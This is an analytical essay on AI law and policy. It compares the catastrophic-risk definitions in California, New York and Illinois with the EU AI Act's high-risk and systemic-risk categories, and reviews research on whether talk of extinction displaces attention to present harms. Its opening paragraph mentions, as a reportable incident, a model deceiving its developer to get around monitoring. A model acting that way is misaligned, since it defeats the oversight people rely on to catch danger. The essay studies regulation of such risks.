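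Some incidents must be reported even if they cause fewer than 50 casualties. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it injures one person, and theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is reportable if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident is reportable even without an injury, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Other catastrophic harm is reportable only if it meets the full threshold.

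### The two European categories

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of the 50-person rule. It addresses the two definitions of AI risk mostly in separate chapters, one on uses and the other on models.

Under the EU AI Act, a *high-risk system* is mainly one whose intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also count. The definition doesn't require a death, a financial loss or a minimum amount of computing. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

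Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records, design the system for human oversight and show that it meets the standards before selling it. An organisation using the system must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation. The three state frontier laws, by contrast, leave civil penalties to public authorities and give members of the public no right to sue for violations.

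Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

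Under Article 51, a model falls in this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the provider can try to rebut this. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by simulated attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents, which can include the death of one person.

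| | California | New York | Illinois | EU systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | No fixed number |
| Property damage | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | No fixed amount |
| Training operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Yearly revenue for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
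| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Registration or notification | None | Every two years | Every year | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

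The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the Illinois General Assembly text delays both the safety framework and the audit until 2028. RAISE, as amended, also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Five harms and the words that decide them

The table applies these definitions to five hypothetical harms involving a large developer's model trained above both computing thresholds. "In" means that the definition covers the risk, so somebody has to plan for it or reduce it. It does not mean that a victim would receive compensation.

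| Harm | California: catastrophic risk | EU: high-risk system | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects applicants by ethnicity | Out | In | Doubtful |
| A pathogen made with a model's help kills 60 people | In, with conditions | Out | In |
| A cyberattack costs $400 million | Out | Out | Probably in |
| A teenager dies after months with a chatbot | Out | Out | Doubtful |
| 100,000 clerical jobs gradually disappear | Out | Out | Open to argument |

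California's definition excludes job opportunities lost to a biased hiring tool, however many applicants are rejected. The loss involves no death or property damage in the usual sense, and unlawful rejection is not among the listed kinds of conduct. Annex III specifically lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and it applies whether or not the tool is biased. The systemic-risk definition mentions fundamental rights, but the harm is hard to call "specific" to advanced capabilities because a crude program from 2015 could discriminate just as well. The argument for including it would be stronger if thousands of employers built their tools on the same model and all inherited its bias.

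If a pathogen made with a model's help killed sixty people, the deaths would exceed California's threshold, and biological weapons are on the state's list. But the model's help must have been "expert-level", and the developer could argue that the same instructions were available in a textbook. If the pathogen had instead escaped from a vaccine laboratory that used the model in good faith, the weapons clause would arguably not apply, even with the same death toll, because its drafters had deliberate harm in mind. The EU's systemic-risk definition covers harm to public health without requiring a weapon or a minimum number of deaths. Annex III doesn't help, because it lists intended uses and no model is sold for making pathogens.

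In California, the $400 million cyberattack would fall below the $1 billion threshold, and any part of that sum that came from lost sales rather than damaged or lost property might not count. If the attack shut down hospitals and injured 51 patients, however, the casualty threshold would apply instead of the financial one. The relevant clause also requires the model to have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that a criminal directed at every step might be excluded even if it caused $2 billion in damage. Because the definition covers risks as well as past events, a developer might have to treat a $400 million attack as evidence that its model could cause a larger one.

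Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that helps run critical infrastructure safely, not AI that attacks it. The act's systemic-risk definition fits such attacks better because it mentions public security, and the preamble refers to offensive cyber capabilities. The definition's financial test requires only a "significant impact" on the market, which is less demanding than a $1 billion threshold but much harder to measure.

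The teenager's death meets almost no part of the Californian definition. One death falls short of the threshold of more than 50 people, months of conversation are hard to describe as a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not on the list of crimes. A lawyer might try the separate reporting rule for "loss of control" causing a death, but the chatbot was holding conversations, which is what its maker sold it to do. California passed a separate act on companion chatbots in 2025, so excluding the harm from SB 53 did not leave it without any law.

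Companion chatbots are missing from Annex III too. They might fall under the EU act's separate ban on AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities and is likely to cause significant harm. A single death would probably not amount to systemic risk, although a pattern of emotional dependence among millions of users might. The death could still count as a serious incident, which the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to report if its system directly or indirectly led to it.

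California's definition does not cover the clerical jobs, because replacing a clerk with software is lawful, injures nobody physically, and happens one office at a time. Annex III covers software that chooses which clerk to dismiss, but not software that makes the clerk unnecessary. The systemic-risk definition is more likely to cover these job losses. Only very capable models can take over an office's work, so the losses meet the "specific" test more easily than hiring bias does, and the phrase "society as a whole" might then include them. It is unclear how a developer could reduce the losses under Article 55, other than by selling a less useful model. The EU's code of practice strongly influences how providers apply these words.

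### Why "single incident" excludes slow harm

California's SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, so harms from separate incidents can't be added together, however large the total. The drafters could instead have counted all the deaths a model causes in a year. If a model stole $1,000 from each of 1.1 million people without human supervision, the losses would be $1.1 billion, and theft is one of the acts the definition lists. But whether the definition applied would depend on whether the thefts were one incident or 1.1 million. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident", so a court would have to decide. Sixty suicides after conversations with the same chatbot, in different cities and different months, would be much harder to treat as one incident.

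This wording also excludes one account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society over time. Manipulation reduces trust, surveillance and rights violations weaken political institutions, and economic disruption leaves people with fewer reserves. These harms interact, and eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

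If the shock is a cyberattack on the power grid, the attack itself might meet California's definition, provided an unsupervised model carried it out and enough people died. The years of damage that made the attack so deadly would not meet it, and by the time of the attack a safety report would be of little use. The definition also applies to one developer's model at a time, while accumulative risk can come from dozens of models made by different companies, each contributing little. Deleting the word "single" would therefore not be enough. Drafters would need a rule for adding up harms over time and across companies, and someone with the data to apply it.

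If a model has hundreds of millions of users, many will die each year after asking it about their health, and most of them would have died anyway. A law that counted every such death would apply to any popular product, but a law that counted only deaths the model caused would require medical evidence for each case. Causation is usually easier to establish in a single disaster.

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, biased decisions, manipulation and lost privacy are present harms that can also lead to catastrophe, which complicates the division between the two framings of AI risk. A legislator who accepted this account would have reason to regulate these harms to prevent catastrophe. The EU's definition of systemic risk leaves room for this reading because it does not require the harm to come from a single incident, though under EU law, too, each provider has duties only for its own models.

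### The case for narrow wording, and against it

Drafters have good reasons to keep definitions narrow. Companies need to know whether a law applies before they spend money on training a model, and prosecutors need to know what they must prove. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify.

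Cost to small firms is the other main concern. The findings in SB 53 mention avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier", and the computing threshold does this by excluding nearly all AI businesses. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, for example, falls outside the statute. The EU's high-risk list covers many more companies, including small ones, because it is based on how AI is used rather than on the size of the model.

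One argument for keeping the duties light is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. For this reason John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. On this view, legislators should first find out what developers are doing.

The numbers make coverage fairly certain, but they do much less to settle what counts as a catastrophic risk. The terms "foreseeable", "material", "expert-level" and "substantially similar" are all open to dispute. The large developer also sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. The California State Assembly analysis of the earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed the risks. A company can be fined for breaking its own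 framework, which gives it some reason to word its commitments cautiously.

Critics of SB 53 focus on this dependence on the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly meets this objection, because the auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a disaster.

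California's ordinary incident-reporting duty also leaves out some near misses that could help officials prevent a disaster. It would not apply if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, even though the thieves could use the model later. It generally would not apply either if police stopped a terrorist who had already obtained a workable weapon design from a model. A duty to report major thefts would hardly overwhelm a small office, although the drafters would likely argue that reports of every suspicious event would.

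Computing power and revenue are imperfect measures of danger. In SB 53, California's legislature conceded that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need another law. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue could train a very powerful model and still avoid the heavier duties. EU officials have more flexibility because they can designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it.

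Advocates of the present-harm framing think better thresholds would not solve the main problem, which is that SB 53 concerns events most people will never experience. The act's defenders can reply that it expressly preserves duties under other laws, so civil-rights and consumer law still apply to the hiring tool. That reply is fair where such laws exist and people can use them, but it does not address the harm to the 100,000 clerks, whose former employers may have broken no law.

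Both legislatures expected to revise parts of their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, starting by January 2027, but its assignment does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk". The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. The EU would have to amend the act to add companion chatbots as a new area.

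## Does attention to catastrophe displace attention to present harms?

California's SB 53 does not cover biased hiring tools, but its defenders say other laws can. Many critics of the catastrophic-risk framing think talk of extinction makes those laws less likely to pass. In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the editors of *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* tries to answer that demand. A committee of Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Before ChatGPT was released, one academic in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already complained that the vivid stories in books on superintelligence are easy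 to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk.

The displacement claim is that an agenda has room for only a few problems, so attention to extinction reduces the attention given to bias, lost jobs and privacy. This is hard to test because it requires knowing how much attention those problems would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Attention to bias could rise every year and still be lower than it would have been in that case.

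### Why attention might run out

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes problems as competing for places in "public arenas" such as legislatures, newspapers, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has a fixed number of columns and a committee a fixed number of hearing days. Individuals also have limited compassion to spare for strangers. The number of problems that a society recognises therefore depends on the capacity of its arenas, not on how many harmful conditions exist. Drama and novelty help a problem win a place, so the risk of extinction may have an advantage over a harm that has already been reported many times, such as biased hiring tools.

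Political scientists still start from a similar premise. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* describes politicians as facing a constant flow of information about problems and having to prioritise.

But limited capacity does not determine which problem is displaced. A congressional committee that spends a day on AI and extinction might otherwise have spent it on biased software, or on pandemics or farm subsidies. Two AI risks compete directly only where an institution or official reserves a limited amount of attention for AI, as when a newspaper has one AI reporter or a governor is willing to sign one big AI bill a year. Concern about extinction could also increase the attention available for AI, since legislators who set up an AI committee because they fear a catastrophe can then use it to discuss deepfakes.

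Displacement could happen in public concern, in officials' attention or in enacted law, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, voters might worry about bias as much as ever while officials stop holding hearings on it, or officials might hold many hearings without passing a law.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.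 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

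| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

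If attention to catastrophe displaced attention to present harms, the headlines should have lowered participants' ratings of present harms. Only one rating fell, that of perceived impact in February. The fall just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. A simple average of the two impact results is a small fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. As expected, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group of the June experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

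This is good evidence against the simple claim that frightening headlines make people less concerned about bias. It is weaker evidence against Hilgartner and Bosk, because a rating scale has no carrying capacity. Participants can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a committee has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks in the first two experiments, which comes closer to a forced choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

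In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

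### Which harms move people to act

People can worry about a problem without acting on it, and campaigners care more about which worries lead people to sign a petition or write to a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four messages and had to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last.

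Human extinction similarly ranked last in a British trial in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about AI harms and used an index to measure their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with one another and are not percentages of people who acted. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

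Neither team had an obvious motive to make extinction look like a weak message. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and their paper takes extinction seriously as a risk. But they had already argued on psychological grounds for talking about everyday harms instead, so the test supported a strategy they favoured. Social Change Lab appears to have initiated its own study. In its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked for $52,750 and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately.

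The two tests agree about extinction but not about jobs, which came first in the United States and did only moderately well in Britain. These results don't contradict each other, because the countries and methods differ. Trippenbach and colleagues also had reason to be cautious about their jobs result, because people in American focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

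Catastrophe also covers several themes, and messages about weapons outperformed those about extinction. The weapons messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab's research found that autonomous weapons do more than any other issue to make the public see AI as a threat. People are apparently not most ready to act on the harm that frightens them most.

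If anything, these results suggest that present harms displace attention to extinction, because people put present harms first when they have to choose. Extinction may never have had enough public attention to displace anything. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until news stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025.

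Attention to present harms and attention to catastrophe may even reinforce each other. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played scripted messages to groups of American conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. Warnings from AI executives had failed to convince conservatives, and a real incident worked better. Yet participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The groups were small, and the consultancy had written the script to win support for safety rules, so the results show what can persuade people, not how opinion forms on its own.

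### Officials' attention

The evidence on officials is less direct, because the two main studies predate the surge of extinction talk in 2023. Schiff's study of tweets did not track a catastrophe frame, but it can help show whether one way of talking about AI displaces another. In early 2017, members of Congress hardly mentioned ethics when they tweeted about AI. By the end of 2019, about half of their AI tweets mentioned it, more than mentioned innovation. Tweets about competition with China rose from almost none to about a quarter over the same period. Attention to ethics and to competition therefore grew together, and innovation remained a common theme throughout.

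A tweet has room for several frames, though, and members can always send another. Congress's agenda is much tighter than its Twitter feed.

Schiff's estimates of public influence are also small in absolute terms. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher than usual, Congress's AI messages rose by 22 percent. Since all of Congress sent fewer than seven such messages in an average week, that is about one and a half extra tweets. The rise was 20 percent for innovation and 13 percent for ethics, but the ethics figure could easily be due to chance. The data are too limited to distinguish a weak influence from none, so they don't show that Congress ignored the public on ethics.

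*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators' offices. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The researchers also varied the framing. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The researchers then counted who clicked on a link, registered for a webinar, or attended one.

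*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the original paper, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control version and stories raised it by 34 percent. The ethical and economic frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff found no difference between the parties. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI and offices in legislatures with more resources were more likely to respond.

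Emails about a wrongful arrest interested legislators as much as emails about a contest with China, which is encouraging for the present-harm framing. But each office received only one email, so no staff member had to choose between the frames, and none of the emails warned of extinction. Clicking also takes a legislator almost no time, whereas sponsoring a bill leaves less time for other bills.

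### Innovation and rivalry with China

Schiff's two other frames, innovation and competition with China, may hinder legislation on present harms and catastrophic risks more than attention to one hinders legislation on the other. Advocates of the innovation frame usually want money for research and training, while those who use the competition frame warn that the United States could lose an economic and military contest. Advocates of either frame can argue against almost any costly rule, whichever harm it addresses.

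The innovation frame has helped defeat at least one bill aimed at catastrophic risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the largest AI models partly because it might burden the state's companies and slow innovation (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). He also objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. Congress also supports AI more often than it addresses the risks, which is consistent with the frame's influence. But even without the frame, research funding would be easier to agree on than a new legal duty.

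Rivalry with China has a more mixed effect, because it favours some risks over others. Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, yet most of them supported a binding international agreement. Legislators concerned about AI-assisted weapons or stolen models can present them as part of this rivalry, but that framing is of very little use for harms such as a bank's software refusing someone a mortgage.

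The general public is probably not the source of the innovation frame's strength. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that people usually preferred safety to economic opportunity when they had to choose. Engagious's participants did not believe many of the promises in an optimistic script about health, food and the economy. On Twitter, by contrast, the public messages in Schiff's data mentioned innovation almost four times as often as ethics, probably because people who post under an AI hashtag are unusually keen on AI, as Schiff suspects. If members of Congress take those posts for public opinion, they will overestimate how much voters care about innovation.

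### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, rebuilt the critics' case as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation;
- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
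- it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues check whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

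Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But some think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of catastrophe, and a richer industry could in principle also spend more on fixing bias.

On executives, they reply that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually while playing down the dangers. Executives' influence therefore probably comes from money and position, not from talk of extinction. This is a fair point, but it does less to answer the charge that some companies promote talk of catastrophic risk for their own benefit, since a company that became powerful without that argument can still use it.

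The evidence on corporate framing is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google withdrew an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns with regulators. These cases show companies responding to a present harm and allegedly suppressing discussion of risk, but not what those companies emphasise to legislators. Swoboda and colleagues accept that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it explicitly played down current harms.

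Their evidence about politicians was strong when they wrote. In California's 2024 session, Newsom had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. That evidence is now dated. Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, in 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and Colorado repealed its duty on algorithmic discrimination. These changes do not prove that attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms, but they do show that California's 2024 session is no longer typical.

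Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. Rules that make companies test today's models may also reduce the chance of a later disaster. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) go further and link present harms to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaner training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they don't rule out distraction.

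Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. More seriously, the paper's reconstruction makes the critics' case easier to attack than it needs to be. A critic could drop the claims about investment, executives and corporate framing and keep a single premise from Hilgartner and Bosk, that the time and expertise a given legislature has for AI are fixed in the short run. If so, work on a frontier bill leaves less time for a hiring bill, whatever anyone's motives. The replies about hype and tobacco companies would not address that argument, which would need evidence about how legislatures spend their time.

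### What surveys cannot show about statutes

Researchers can't run an experiment to test whether talk of extinction displaces present harms in enacted law, so they have to judge from the legislative record. That record is evidence against a strong version of the claim. The European Union put both definitions of AI risk into one act. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024, a year after the extinction statement made front pages. In the first half of 2026, American states passed far more laws on companion chatbots than on frontier models. If something displaced algorithmic discrimination in state legislatures, it was more likely another present harm than extinction.

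Public opinion is a poor guide to what passes in any case. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. Jobs also came first in the American message test. Yet federal documents hardly ever deal with inequality and job quality in detail. Extinction came last in both message tests, and three states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk. (Those laws also cover disasters far smaller than extinction, including the weapons that respondents found more persuasive.)

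Trippenbach and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to AI's low priority among voters. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome on issues that few voters put first, so a frontier law can pass without a mass movement, and many people can worry about jobs without leading to legislation.

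The reassuring result from Hoes and Gilardi could be correct and still have little bearing on legislation. A survey could find that voters worry about both harms equally even if a committee chair, with time for only one AI bill before the session ended, picked the one about catastrophe. Better evidence would come from comparing similar legislatures that did and did not take up a frontier bill, to see whether discrimination bills got fewer hearings or lost their sponsors in those that did.

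## How events open the way for some risks and not others

A committee chair with time for only one AI bill often chooses it based on recent news. A product launch, a lawsuit by a dead boy's mother or a researcher's resignation can bring a subject to legislators' attention within days. Yet many such events lead to no law. An event isn't always necessary either, since California, New York and Illinois legislated on AI catastrophes without having suffered one.

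### Three streams and someone to join them

Of Kingdon's three streams, the problem and politics streams don't produce bills. The problem stream only brings a condition to officials' attention, and the politics stream changes when elections replace officials, interest groups mobilise or the public mood shifts.

Bills come from the proposal stream, where specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups work on ideas for years, often before anyone has a use for them. Kingdon compared these ideas to a "primeval soup" in which most die out. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) states that a proposal needs to be technically feasible, affordable and consistent with the values of the people who will decide on it.

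A *policy entrepreneur* is someone who invests time and reputation in a proposal and then looks for a problem to attach it to. This person may be a senator, a civil servant or a bereaved parent. When a policy window opens, the entrepreneur has to present the proposal as the answer to what is worrying officials at the time. Some windows are predictable. For the EU, *Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda* (Cvetkovska, 2021) lists the arrival of a new Commission and the publication of its annual work programme. Others open without warning, and an entrepreneur without a draft ready will probably miss them.

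Advocates of the present-harm framing had particular trouble with the proposal stream. Schiff's 2023 study covers 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Ethics came up in 57 of them and innovation in 59, but the broad statements about ethics often led to no specific policy. Schiff suggests that privacy did better than most ethical concerns because engineers can offer technical fixes for it, whereas remedies for inequality conflict with values that many American officials hold.

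### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the dramatic events in Kingdon's problem stream. He defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. With no advance notice, powerful groups have no time to prepare their account of what happened, and outsiders get a hearing they would normally be denied.

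Oil spills were one of his main examples. Bills on liability for spills had been stuck in Congress for about fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill made the subject urgent, but legislators had been arguing over what the law should contain since the 1970s.

ChatGPT's release doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because a product launch injures nobody and isn't tied to a particular place. Schiff had the same problem and widened the definition to include technical advances, experts' warnings and games between people and machines. Nearly 96 percent of the events in his documents concerned technology, expert opinion, business or geopolitics. Forty documents mentioned at least one event of that sort, while only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests,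 sexist hiring software, self-driving car crashes, and Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about advanced AI hardly appeared.

Schiff coded these documents alone, and most of them came from the executive branch, so legislators may have been more responsive than his figures suggest. Still, the officials who wrote America's AI strategy made very little use of cases with identifiable victims, which journalists had been reporting for years.

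### General-purpose models before and after ChatGPT

Negotiators had already written several drafts of the EU's AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so drafts from before and after the release can be compared. The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then amend them. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its compromise drafts.

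| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate duties |
| 29 November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Outside the act unless part of a high-risk application |
| 13 May 2022 | Council draft under France | Some high-risk rules, if the model may be used in a high-risk system |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position under the Czech Republic | The same idea, with details left for later |
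| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position | Risk-reduction duties for all "foundation models" |
| 8 December 2023 | Political deal | Documentation for most models, risk-reduction duties for those with systemic risk |

Commission officials decided in 2020 to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology, according to the Deccan Herald. Under that approach, strict rules would apply to a hiring program but not to the model inside it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent twenty pages of comments on the draft and objected that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. According to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the same gap in August 2021. Uuk has an interest in this history because he helped shape the final provisions,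 but the Council's drafts support his account.

Slovenia's draft mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to exclude it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the key passage, under which selling such a system would not in itself trigger any obligation. France reversed this six months later. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that might be used in a high-risk product. The provider would have had to manage risks, check its training data and keep technical records. The draft exempted small and medium-sized firms and any provider that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

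The Council's position of December 2022 kept France's idea but left the details to a later implementing act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the 2023 deal, explains the delay as a way to get around growing disagreement between governments. Ministers adopted the position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much.

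Lawmakers were therefore already moving to include general-purpose models in the act. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a year later, the EU would probably still have regulated these models, but with weaker rules that were tied to high-risk uses and easy to escape through the small print.

ChatGPT's launch made stronger rules politically possible. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 news articles from the twelve months around the launch. It found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months afterwards and that journalists linked AI more closely with danger. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had wanted the act to cover models like the one behind ChatGPT before the launch. In May 2023 he told Table.Media, in *AI rapporteur* (2023), that governments had thought it too early the previous autumn,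 but that "the reality has changed". He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules* that any remaining doubt about the need for rules had vanished. Tudorache closely fits the textbook description of a policy entrepreneur, because he had the proposal before most of his colleagues saw the problem.

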